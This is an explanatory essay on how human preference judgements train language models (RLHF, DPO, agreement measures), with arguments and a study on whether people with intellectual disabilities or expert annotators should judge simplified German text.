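# Whose Feedback Should Train Language Models: Underrepresented Groups or Expert Annotators

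## How human judgements train a language model, and who supplies them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. This first stage, called pre-training, gives a model grammar and a good deal of knowledge, but it does not make the model answer questions helpfully or clearly. Developers therefore train their models further on people's judgements. Most commonly, a person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the marked one more likely. This person is a rater, though much of the literature uses "annotator" or "labeller".

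Raters have mostly been contract workers, with specialists for harder subjects. Some researchers argue that the people who will use a system should do more of the judging. This argument is strongest for people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom need simplified text and few of whom have had a say in how software produces it. A specialist in simplification can tell whether a text follows the rules of the craft, while a reader with an intellectual disability can report how it reads to its intended audience. If they prefer different texts, the choice of rater changes the model.

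### From a choice on a screen to a score

Suppose a model has to simplify the sentence "The office will remain closed until further notice owing to maintenance work" and produces two versions. Text A reads: "The office is closed. Workers are repairing it. We do not know when it will open again." Text B reads: "The office is closed for repairs until further notice."

Before people compare its answers, a language model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe later developers copied, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, many with answers that hired workers wrote by hand (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives three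 reasons for moving on to comparisons. Good examples are expensive, no single answer is correct for qualities such as tone or politeness, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

When a rater compares two outputs and picks one, the result is a preference pair, which consists of the input, the preferred output and the rejected output. Liu and colleagues give a real example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. It is unclear from the pair which of these qualities decided the choice, and the standard training formulas have no term for who the rater was.

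To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each text has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 for text A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters.

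The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the lead from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting lead is about 1. If they split evenly, it is zero, whether they form two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences or have no preference and choose at random.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two steps. First, the developer trains a reward model to score preferred texts higher than rejected ones. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts for this purpose. Each labeller ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. In the second step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language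 model towards answers that score well.

That second step penalises the language model for drifting too far from the SFT model. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so without the penalty the language model can produce text that scores well but that no rater would like. Raters' judgements therefore affect the finished model indirectly, through a reward model that extrapolates from the pairs people judged to the far larger number of texts that nobody saw.

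### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus a β-weighted penalty for drift. That objective has a known best solution: the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each text y and multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

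r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes text y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward last term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, which contains nothing but the probabilities of the two texts:

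loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. It is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred text, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected text. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio an implicit reward because it serves as the score.

Take β = 0.1, and suppose that the reference model gives text A a log-probability of −20 and text B one of −18. (Any particular passage is very improbable, so figures like these are large and negative.) The reference model is then about seven times likelier to write B, the text the rater rejected. Training starts from that point and could lead to several places:

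| | log π(A) | log π(B) | Shift in A | Shift in B | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | −18 | −21 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome 2 | −21 | −24 | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome 3 | −19.5 | −18.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 |

In Outcome 1, the model has become more likely to write A and less likely to write B, as one would hope. Outcome 2 has the same loss, but the model is now less likely to write A than it was before training. The probability of B has fallen further, and the lost probability has gone to texts that no rater judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes this pattern as a known weakness of DPO whose practical effect is still unclear.

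In outcome 3 the margin is positive, so A has the higher implicit reward, but the model would still write B nearly three times as often. A common measure of success is the win rate, the share of preference pairs held back from training in which the text the rater preferred has the higher implicit reward. All three outcomes count as wins by this measure. A high win rate is therefore evidence that training has moved the model towards the raters' choices, but rather weak evidence that they would like what it now writes.

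The parameter β sets how far the model must move to fit a pair. For the formula to give A a probability of 0.73, the margin must reach 1, which takes a gap of 10 between the two shifts when β is 0.1 and a gap of 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. Each training step also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the annotator, so an accidental click that contradicts the rest of the data gets more weight when less would be better.

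DPO requires few resources by the standards of the field, and Lambert credits it with opening preference training to many groups that could not have run full RLHF. One such group, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), used DPO in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization* to train German simplification models on judgements from people with intellectual disabilities and from simplification experts.

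### Consistency and agreement

A preference is only worth training on if it is stable. Within-rater consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair of responses again, and between-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer on the same pair.

The two figures should be read together. If raters nearly always repeat their own choices but often differ from one another, they probably have different tastes or needs. If a rater reverses half of her choices when shown the same texts again, we learn little from her disagreement with others. Even perfect consistency can mislead, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand text will repeat every choice unless the researcher swaps the sides.

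Raw percentages also flatter the raters, because two people choosing between two options will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks right | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs, an observed agreement of 0.73. If each had kept the same overall leaning towards left or right but chosen without looking, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.514 of the pairs. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the raters achieved:

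kappa = (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.44

A kappa of zero means the raters agreed at chance level, one means they agreed perfectly, and a negative value means they agreed below chance level. The correction for chance can be large. If two raters each pick the left-hand text 90% of the time and agree on 85 pairs out of 100, their kappa is 0.17, because they would be expected to agree on 82 pairs by chance.

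Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but counts disagreements. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the table above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Researchers tend to choose alpha when they have more than two raters or when some raters skipped items, which often happens when the work is tiring.

Low agreement between raters does not always mean bad data. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement measures suit tasks where raters should converge on a standard, but not tasks where raters represent a population with real disagreements.

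### Experts, target groups and pools

An expert rater is someone the developer chooses because they have professional training in the task, such as a translator into simplified language, a physician or a speech therapist. The target group is the people the system should serve. Someone can belong to both groups, such as a speech therapist who stutters.

Pools of raters also differ in their make-up. A representative pool matches a defined population, so a group that makes up 1% of the population makes up about 1% of the pool. A diverse pool covers a wide range of relevant differences, however common each is in the population, and may include far more members of a small group than a representative pool would.

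The size of a random pool of raters strongly affects whether it includes people with intellectual disabilities. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, defines intellectual disability as limits, beginning in childhood or adolescence, in both intellectual functioning (such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience) and adaptive functioning (the skills needed to communicate, get along with others and live independently). The manual puts the prevalence at about 10 in 1,000 people. At that rate, a random pool of 40 raters has roughly a two-in-three chance of including nobody with an intellectual disability, while a pool of 1,000 would include about ten. The manual grades severity by everyday functioning, not IQ score, so people with the same diagnosis can differ a great deal in what they can read.

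Much of the text that publishers write for people with intellectual disabilities is in Easy Language, also known as Easy Read or Easy-to-Read. Easy Language is strongly simplified and follows published rules, which typically call for short sentences, common words and explanations of difficult terms. Advocates and publishers first developed it for people with intellectual disabilities, but other readers use it too. Automatic text simplification, which uses software to make ordinary text easier to read, serves a wider public that includes language learners and people with low literacy. Gao and colleagues point out that these audiences have different needs and that developers seldom tailor a system specifically to people with intellectual disabilities.

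### Who supplies the judgements

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, and it screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers. Screening for agreement is a sensible way to get careful work, but it also selects for people who judge as the researchers do.

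These labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if each chose either side about equally often. For most comparisons, however, Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one labeller, so they could not have seen any disagreement.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of its own labellers. A second set of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. When reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers were tested on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. These results are reassuring about similar labellers, but the second set came through the same two companies, so we can infer little about users outside that workforce. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers were "clearly not representative"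 of everyone the models would affect, and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to labellers from that group.

The sources of this training data have changed considerably since then. By Lambert's account, as of late November 2026, stronger models now write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics and code, software can often check an answer without a rater. Automation has replaced people least in preference data, but even there AI raters supply much of the data. An AI rater is a language model that compares two answers, often using written principles. In the earliest large-scale example, Anthropic's "constitutional AI", the feedback model received two answers along with principles from a written constitution, and picked the better answer.

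Price explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as less noisy but more biased. An AI rater's mistakes are therefore more likely to all lean the same way, and averaging more judgements will not remove them.

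Laboratories that still want human judgements usually buy them from specialist vendors. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract of around $500,000 buys weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw away much of the early material. Demand for work in mathematics and coding is so high that buyers must book it weeks ahead. Human effort has shifted towards writing prompts and towards tasks at the limit of what models can do, which favour people with specialist knowledge.

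The laboratories' own documents are brief on the subject. Anthropic (2026) lists the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released that September, as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says the data may also include users' feedback and bug reports or data that users have agreed to share, so an ordinary person can become a rater by reporting a bad answer. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, has a section on crowd workers. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, the company says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and requires those platforms to pay fairly. These descriptions don't give the proportions. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown,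 and he lists the raters' demographics and the number of people needed to represent a population among the field's open questions.

### Replace, supplement, or neither

People with intellectual disabilities have had little part in any of these arrangements. Gao and colleagues write that when simplification researchers involve them at all, they typically do so at the end, to evaluate outputs that nobody then revises in response. Involving them earlier means making them raters whose choices are used in the training loss. No software can yet certify that a text is easy for a given reader, so a person has to judge.

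The target group's judgements could replace those of experts, so that only the group's preference pairs shape the model. They could instead supplement the experts' judgements, but then someone must decide who should judge what, and how much weight each side should get when they conflict. Or neither change might be right, because the experts' judgements might serve readers well enough as they are, or a preference might be the wrong thing to ask anyone for. The best option depends partly on things that can be measured, such as how far the two groups' choices differ and how stable those choices are. It also depends on whether raters are there to apply the developer's standards, to provide evidence, or to exercise some authority over the result. Coyne distinguishes these roles, but most developers leave the distinction unstated.

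## What a rater's judgement is for

Suppose a rater with an intellectual disability prefers one of two simplified sentences, and the developer who hired her thinks the other is better. Whether he has any reason to accept her choice depends on why he asked her. Coyne describes three roles a rater might have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. A rater should answer as the designers would, so they have no reason to keep an answer they think is wrong. InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", settled edge cases for the labellers in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off for applicants.

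In the evidence role, a rater tells the designers something they don't already know and would be irrational to ignore. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's attitudes, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work on RLHF in this role because the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. But it also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which in his view diluted their judgement with the researchers' own.

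In the authority role, the raters' choice gives the designers a reason to follow it because of who the raters are, whether or not the choice is correct. Coyne compares such a pool of raters to a "mini-legislature". A single rater has no such authority. A pool has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by its choices, which companies seldom do explicitly.

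Coyne derives different working methods from each role. Applied to text simplification, they look roughly like this:

| Role | Whom to pick | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which version fits our rules better?" | Designers' own answers; agreement scores | Majority label; treat disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, which version keeps the meaning?" | Agreement scores | Usually a majority label |
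| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Which version would most readers prefer?" | Neither designers' answers nor agreement scores | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Which version should the system produce?" | Neither designers' answers nor agreement scores | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual default |

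Agreement scores appear in the table only where raters should converge on one answer, because elsewhere a low score may reflect a divided population. Suppose that on every pair 60% of readers favour one text and 40% the other. Two readers picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which gives a kappa of about 0.04 if the favourite appears equally often on each side. By the usual standards, data with a kappa this low are worthless, yet every rater may have reported a real preference. A developer who removed raters until the score was acceptable would be discarding the evidence that readers are divided. Recording only the majority's choice also loses information, since a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split get the same label.

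### Why some roles do not mix

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension inconsistent. Authority requires raters whose judgement is independent of the designers, and choosing people because they agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all remove that independence. For example, a company might announce that people with intellectual disabilities will have the final say over its simplification system, then drop everyone who disagrees with its chief editor on more than a quarter of the pairs. The remaining raters would mostly confirm what the editor thinks, but the company could still tell the public that disabled people decided. Coyne warns that the raters may then seem responsible for a bad output even though the designers kept control.

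Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because the raters are looking for different things. They don't conflict when the designers only want to find out what readers understand. Both kinds of rater are then looking for the same thing, and the developer should pick raters for their ability to detect it. Evidence and authority are the most compatible. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get at the truth and because the court picks jurors at random.

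The authority role fits this case poorly because Coyne bases it on representing the whole population, which a pool made up only of people with intellectual disabilities does not do. He mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn a place, but that is much less than a right to decide. Giving the target group the last word on simplified text therefore needs a different justification.

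### The case for the target group

One argument for diverse raters comes from standpoint epistemology, a view associated with the philosopher Sandra Harding. It holds that what people can know depends partly on their place in society, and that disadvantaged people can often see things that others miss. Coyne applies this view to raters who judge harm, arguing that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them. If this is right, a developer needs a diverse pool of raters more than a representative one, since the aim is to catch many kinds of harm, including rare ones.

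For simplified text, the claim is quite plausible. A reader knows which sentences she had to reread and which ones felt condescending. Researchers have tested whether lived experience changes the labels people give, using ableist comments and stuttered speech. But the argument covers only what a person can observe from her own position, so a reader with a mild disability has no special insight into what someone with a severe one can follow. A reader may also feel she has understood a text when she has misunderstood it.

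*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines a broader version of this argument, that people know best what is good for them. It contrasts democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide how an AI system should behave, with "epistocratic" ones, which leave the decision to experts. Experts may have biases that disadvantage certain groups, and members of those groups are unlikely to disadvantage themselves. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, and anyone who accuses the experts of bias should show that it is a real risk and that a vote would avoid it. The paper also separates the claim that participation typically makes people better off from the claim that it does so in a particular case. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it would be enough here because we only need to know whether these readers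 get better texts when they do the judging.

The target group also bears the consequences. If a simplified letter leaves out a deadline, the reader loses the benefit, while the person who approved the text loses nothing. This gives readers a motive to judge carefully, and perhaps also a right to be asked, even if asking them doesn't improve the result. Steingrüber and Baum try to base such a right on coercion. The people who set an AI system's rules can indirectly restrict what its users are free to do. But this is coercion only if users cannot easily go elsewhere. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can buy it in a shop, unless the assistant has become the standard way to shop.

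By that test, readers of Easy Language have a stronger claim than most chatbot users. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's style can try another, but someone who cannot read an official letter and receives only one automatic simplification of it has no alternative. Offering readers more than one version might therefore remedy the problem more easily than giving anyone authority over the model.

### What the disability convention requires

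The strongest source of a right to take part is international law. Article 4(3) of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* obliges states to "closely consult with and actively involve persons with disabilities", through their representative organisations, when making laws, policies and other decisions that concern disabled people.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interprets this strictly. Under its *General comment No. 7* (2018), an organisation is representative only if disabled people lead, direct and govern it. Organisations "for" disabled people, which provide services or speak on their behalf, may put their own interests first. People with intellectual disabilities have an equal right to take part, with support people and Easy Read documents where they need them. Consultation must begin early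 and affect the final product, and authorities must then explain how they took people's views into account. The committee argues from practical results as well as rights, because lived experience helps disabled people identify which measures will help or hinder them.

The duty to consult binds states, so a private company that picks its own raters to train a language model does not breach Article 4(3). The duty can apply to a public authority that commissions a system to simplify its letters, since the committee lists accessibility requirements among the issues that directly affect disabled people. Paying fifteen individuals to click on sentences would hardly meet it, though, because the authority has to consult organisations about the decisions around the system, such as whether to use it, what it should aim for and who should judge its output. A self-advocacy group that helped to write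 the raters' instructions would come closer to what the committee describes than a large pool of individual raters would.

Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights and act on them, on an equal basis with others. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the committee distinguishes this from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, and insists that weak skills never justify taking legal capacity away. Where nobody can establish what an adult wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences", not on what they think is in the person's best interests. The committee also defends a "right to take risks and make mistakes".

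This reading is contested, and many countries still use some form of best-interests decision. The committee has criticised several of these states, including Germany, where it found in 2023 that a guardianship reform had not eliminated all forms of substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the disabled person (finding reproduced by the International Disability Alliance).

Article 12 concerns legal acts such as signing a contract or consenting to treatment, not choosing between two sentences. It is still a useful analogy, because an expert who picks the sentence she believes is good for the reader is making something like a best-interests decision. However, the committee's argument depends on separating the right to decide from skill at deciding. It therefore supports giving readers authority, but gives no reason to think their judgements are accurate. A developer who wants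 to use those judgements as evidence still has to check how accurate they are.

### The case for experts

Experts draw on training and experience. For example, a translator who has written Easy Language for years has seen many readers struggle with many texts, while an individual reader knows mainly her own difficulties. Coyne accepts that, on the evidence model, developers may prioritise raters with relevant expertise for difficult questions and even exclude those who lack it.

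Faithfulness to the source text is a stronger argument, because readers of a simplified version often cannot judge it. Take the sentence "Objections to this decision must be submitted in writing within four weeks." Text A reads, "You can object to the decision. You have four weeks." Text B reads, "You can object to the decision. You must do this in writing. You have four weeks." Text A is shorter and probably easier, but a reader who relies on it might object by telephone and lose her case. If she sees only A and B, she cannot know whether the requirement to object in writing came from the original or the model invented it. Showing her the original won't help if she needed it simplified. Someone who can read the source has to check for this kind of error, although for a sentence this simple that person needn't be a professional.

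Experts and designers are also easier to hold responsible. When an editor signs off on a text, for example, we know who is responsible for any mistakes. Coyne observes that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, whereas evidence and authority disperse some of it, because the developer can say it had good grounds for not interfering. If a model trained on readers' choices regularly drops legal conditions, it would be absurd to blame the readers, and there may be nobody to blame unless someone else has clearly accepted the task of checking.

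### The case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that this participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead democratize AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

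The objection about duplication seems weak for people with intellectual disabilities. Existing institutions had plenty of opportunity to listen to them, yet the UN committee observes that others still often decide for them. The objection about resources is harder to dismiss. Rating can be slow and tiring, and if the company gets most of the benefit, asking a disadvantaged group to do more of it may add to the unfairness. Himmelreich's point about the wrong response also has some force, because better raters don't help a reader whose local office publishes nothing in Easy Language.

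Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of scepticism in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight common arguments against democratizing AI that look plausible but, they contend, rest on misconceptions, though they grant that it may have real drawbacks. According to an essay published by Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, democratic control of AI would be imperfect, but control by corporate boards is worse. One can also accept much of the criticism and draw the opposite conclusion, that if being asked for an opinion gives people no control, this may be a reason to give them some.

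Hiring more ordinary people as raters does not by itself settle any of this. Steingrüber and Baum stress that RLHF puts standards into a model in the same way whether experts or the public chose them. They also argue that no democratic procedure can justify anything else until its own rules, such as who may vote and whether votes count equally, have been justified. For a pool of people with intellectual disabilities, someone has to decide whether a diagnosis is necessary and whether people who cannot read at all should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with participation, at least for some applications.

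### Can numbers make up for expertise?

Target-group raters might each be less reliable than an expert at some task and still be more reliable as a group. The argument for this relies on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, each voter picks it with the same probability p, and the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

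In an invented example, fifteen raters are each right 55% of the time, four experts are each right 80% of the time, and each group decides by majority vote. The fifteen raters reach the right answer when at least eight of them vote correctly, which happens 65.4% of the time. All four experts are right with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, exactly three are right with probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096, and they split two against two with probability 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.1536. If a coin toss decides ties, the experts reach the right answer with probability 0.4096 + 0.4096 + 0.0768 = 0.896, or 89.6% of the time.

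So the experts are much more accurate, and it would take roughly 160 raters at 55% to match them. But the result depends heavily on individual accuracy. Fifteen raters who are each right 65% of the time reach 88.7%, almost as high as the experts, and at 70% they reach 95.0%. Using the original fifteen raters instead of a coin to break the experts' ties raises the experts' accuracy from 89.6% to 92.0%.

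Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Raters see the same two sentences, and the same features will attract or mislead many of them. Suppose that on half of the pairs everyone in a pool reacts to some common feature and gives the same answer, which is right as often as a single rater would be. On those pairs, the pool is worth one rater:

| Pool | Accuracy of one rater | Majority, independent errors | Majority, same answer on half the pairs |
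|---|---|---|---|
| 15 raters | 55% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| 15 raters | 65% | 88.7% | 76.8% |
| 4 raters | 80% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Unlimited raters | 55% | approaches 100% | approaches 77.5% |

When raters share errors, even an unlimited number of raters who are each right 55% of the time do worse than four experts. Experts share errors too, and those who learned from the same rulebook may share more of them.

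The problem gets worse if the common feature misleads raters. Suppose raters prefer shorter sentences, and on a fifth of the pairs the shorter sentence has lost a condition, as Text A did. Raters who are right on 15% of these pairs and 65% of the others are still right on 55% overall. But a majority vote of fifteen raters will be wrong on nearly all of the misleading pairs, and adding raters makes this more certain. Two raters will also agree on 74.5% of the misleading pairs and only 54.5% of the others, so agreement is highest where raters are most often wrong.

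*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two main premises are in fundamental tension here. One can make the errors independent by considering only pairs that share a misleading feature, but the raters may no longer be right more than half the time on those pairs.

Steingrüber and Baum add two objections to using the theorem as an argument for democracy. Experts can vote too, so either side can benefit from numbers. The theorem also assumes a correct answer. If readers are simply reporting what they like, nobody is 55% or 80% right, and the calculation doesn't apply. Where there is a correct answer, who is more accurate depends on the question. Simplification experts may be the 80% raters when the task is to spot a missing condition, and the 55% raters when the task is to predict which sentence a particular reader will find confusing.

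### Which of two simplified sentences is better?

Suppose a rater has to say whether Text A or Text B is better. If she is extending the designers' judgement, the better text is the one they would choose under their own rules. An expert who knows those rules will probably be best at picking it, and the designers can correct her mistakes.

If the rater is supplying evidence, "better" has to be divided into separate questions. The first is whether a text preserves the meaning of its source, and B does this better. The second is whether readers understand the text. Readers are the natural source of evidence for that, though testing what they understood may give better evidence than asking their opinion. The third is which text readers prefer, and here the developer should ask a range of readers and record the split, without expecting them to agree.

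Authority is appropriate for the questions that remain once the facts are known. Suppose B is faithful but some readers give up before the end, while more people finish A but a few of them miss the requirement to write. Somebody has to decide how to balance those losses. Reasonable people will differ, and neither a linguist nor a comprehension test can settle it. Coyne considers both extension and authority defensible for questions of this kind. The readers are the ones who will lose their cases or give up on their letters, so their claim to decide seems strongest here.

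Coyne recommends that developers separate such questions and set up a different process for each. The usual practice is to ask one question and store one click. If a reader chooses A and an expert chooses B, the preference pair looks the same whether they disagree about the same thing or the reader reported which text was easier and the expert reported which was more accurate.

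## A direct comparison: people with intellectual disabilities and experts judge the same simplified texts

Gao and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities and specialists in simplification to choose one from each of the same 3,009 pairs of simplified German sentences, and recorded both groups' choices in the same way. They trained separate models on each group's choices, then had each group judge whether its own models had improved. Most of the experts thought theirs had, but the people with intellectual disabilities more often preferred the models' output from before this training.

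The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), which trains simplification models on a language model's judgements instead of people's, cites a later version of the study from a 2026 workshop on language technology for equality, diversity and inclusion. Four of the study's five authors work at Swiss universities. The fifth works in Graz at capito.ai, which has its own software for simplifying German.

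Gao and colleagues wanted one model for the whole group rather than one for each reader. Tailoring a model to individuals usually means building profiles of them, and they consider profiling people with intellectual disabilities unethical and, in many countries, illegal.

### How the researchers made the pairs

The sentences came from the Austrian Press Agency, which publishes news at several levels of difficulty. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used 3,600 sentences at level B1, each with a professional's simpler version at level A2. These levels are from a European scale for language learners that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. So even the "complex" sentences at this stage were fairly easy, averaging about 13 words.

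The researchers tried to remove pairs that would train a model to simplify badly. In one pair, "But there are big differences" had become "Not every vanilla ice cream contains the same amount of air". The new sentence presumably made sense in an article about ice cream, but a model trained on many such pairs would learn to invent facts.

This stage produced three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1, a German-adapted Llama 3 called DiscoLeo, and a German-adapted Mistral model called LeoLM. They are small by the standards of late 2026, but a single graphics processor was enough to train them.

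To make the preference pairs, the researchers took another 8,000 sentences from the agency's news and had each model write 20 simplifications of each one. Thirteen people with strong German and a background in computational linguistics picked two versions by the same model, without knowing which one. Both versions had to follow from the original and be accessible to people with intellectual disabilities. The pair creators also looked for versions that carried equal information but simplified in different ways, for example one that split the sentence and one that paraphrased it. They could skip a sentence if they found no suitable pair. They created 3,037 pairs, nearly all of which went into the final dataset, HF4ATS.

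This procedure protected the raters from nonsense, but it also meant that the target group could only choose among texts that people without intellectual disabilities had already judged accessible. The pair creators also applied the rules differently from one another. Overall they marked 78% of pairs as carrying equal information, but one of them marked only 35% and another marked every pair.

Two versions of a short news sentence may not differ much if they carry the same information and have both passed a quality check. Gao and colleagues report that target-group raters sometimes had trouble choosing because the two texts were too similar or suited them equally well. The screen had a button under each text but none for "no difference".

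### One button for two groups

The button read "Diesen Text verstehe ich besser", which means "I understand this text better". Both groups saw it, but they worked under rather different conditions:

| | Target group | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 15 people with a mild to moderate intellectual disability, average age 27 | 4 native German speakers with expertise in simplification |
| Instructions | A coordinator read them aloud in simplified language and demonstrated the task | Detailed instruction sheet and tutorial video |
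| Original sentence | Hidden from everyone | Hidden from two raters (ea01 and ea03), visible to two (ea02 and ea04) |
| Raters whose choices trained the models | 12 | 4 |

The researchers hid the original text from the target group because a third, harder text would have given them more to read. They also hid it from two of the experts, so that these two would work under the same condition as the target group, and showed it to the other two to make use of their professional training. None of the participants knew that the conditions differed.

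In an example from the study's screenshot, each simplified text contains an error that a rater can find only with the original. The original sentence is about a politician in Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) who used to be treasurer of an association, sits in parliament, and is about to become the party's finance officer. Text 1 calls him the party's new finance chairman and says he was once treasurer of "the association FPÖ", which confuses the association with the party. Text 2 calls him a former member of parliament and says the party is sending him to the finance officer.

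The button's wording, "I understand this text better", creates a further difficulty. A reader with an intellectual disability can take it literally. A simplification expert presumably understands both texts without effort, so when she clicks the button she is probably answering a different question, such as which text is simpler or which would suit the intended reader. In Coyne's terms, the target group was giving evidence about its own understanding, while the experts may have been applying a professional standard. If so, we can't tell from the results how much of any difference between the groups' judgments comes from who they were and how much from the question they answered.

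### How consistent the raters were

To measure consistency, the researchers aimed to show each rater 40 to 45 pairs twice and another 40 to 45 pairs that the rest of the group also judged. The software shuffled the order of the two texts each time it showed a pair.

Ten of the fifteen target-group raters have a kappa for within-rater consistency, and the average is 0.07. Three of these kappas are slightly negative (the lowest is −0.045), four are between 0 and 0.07, and the other three are 0.155, 0.168 and 0.300. The experts' kappas are 0.376, 0.420, 0.745 and 0.755, an average of 0.57. A rater who picks each side about equally often repeats 65% of their choices at a kappa of 0.300 and 88% at 0.755.

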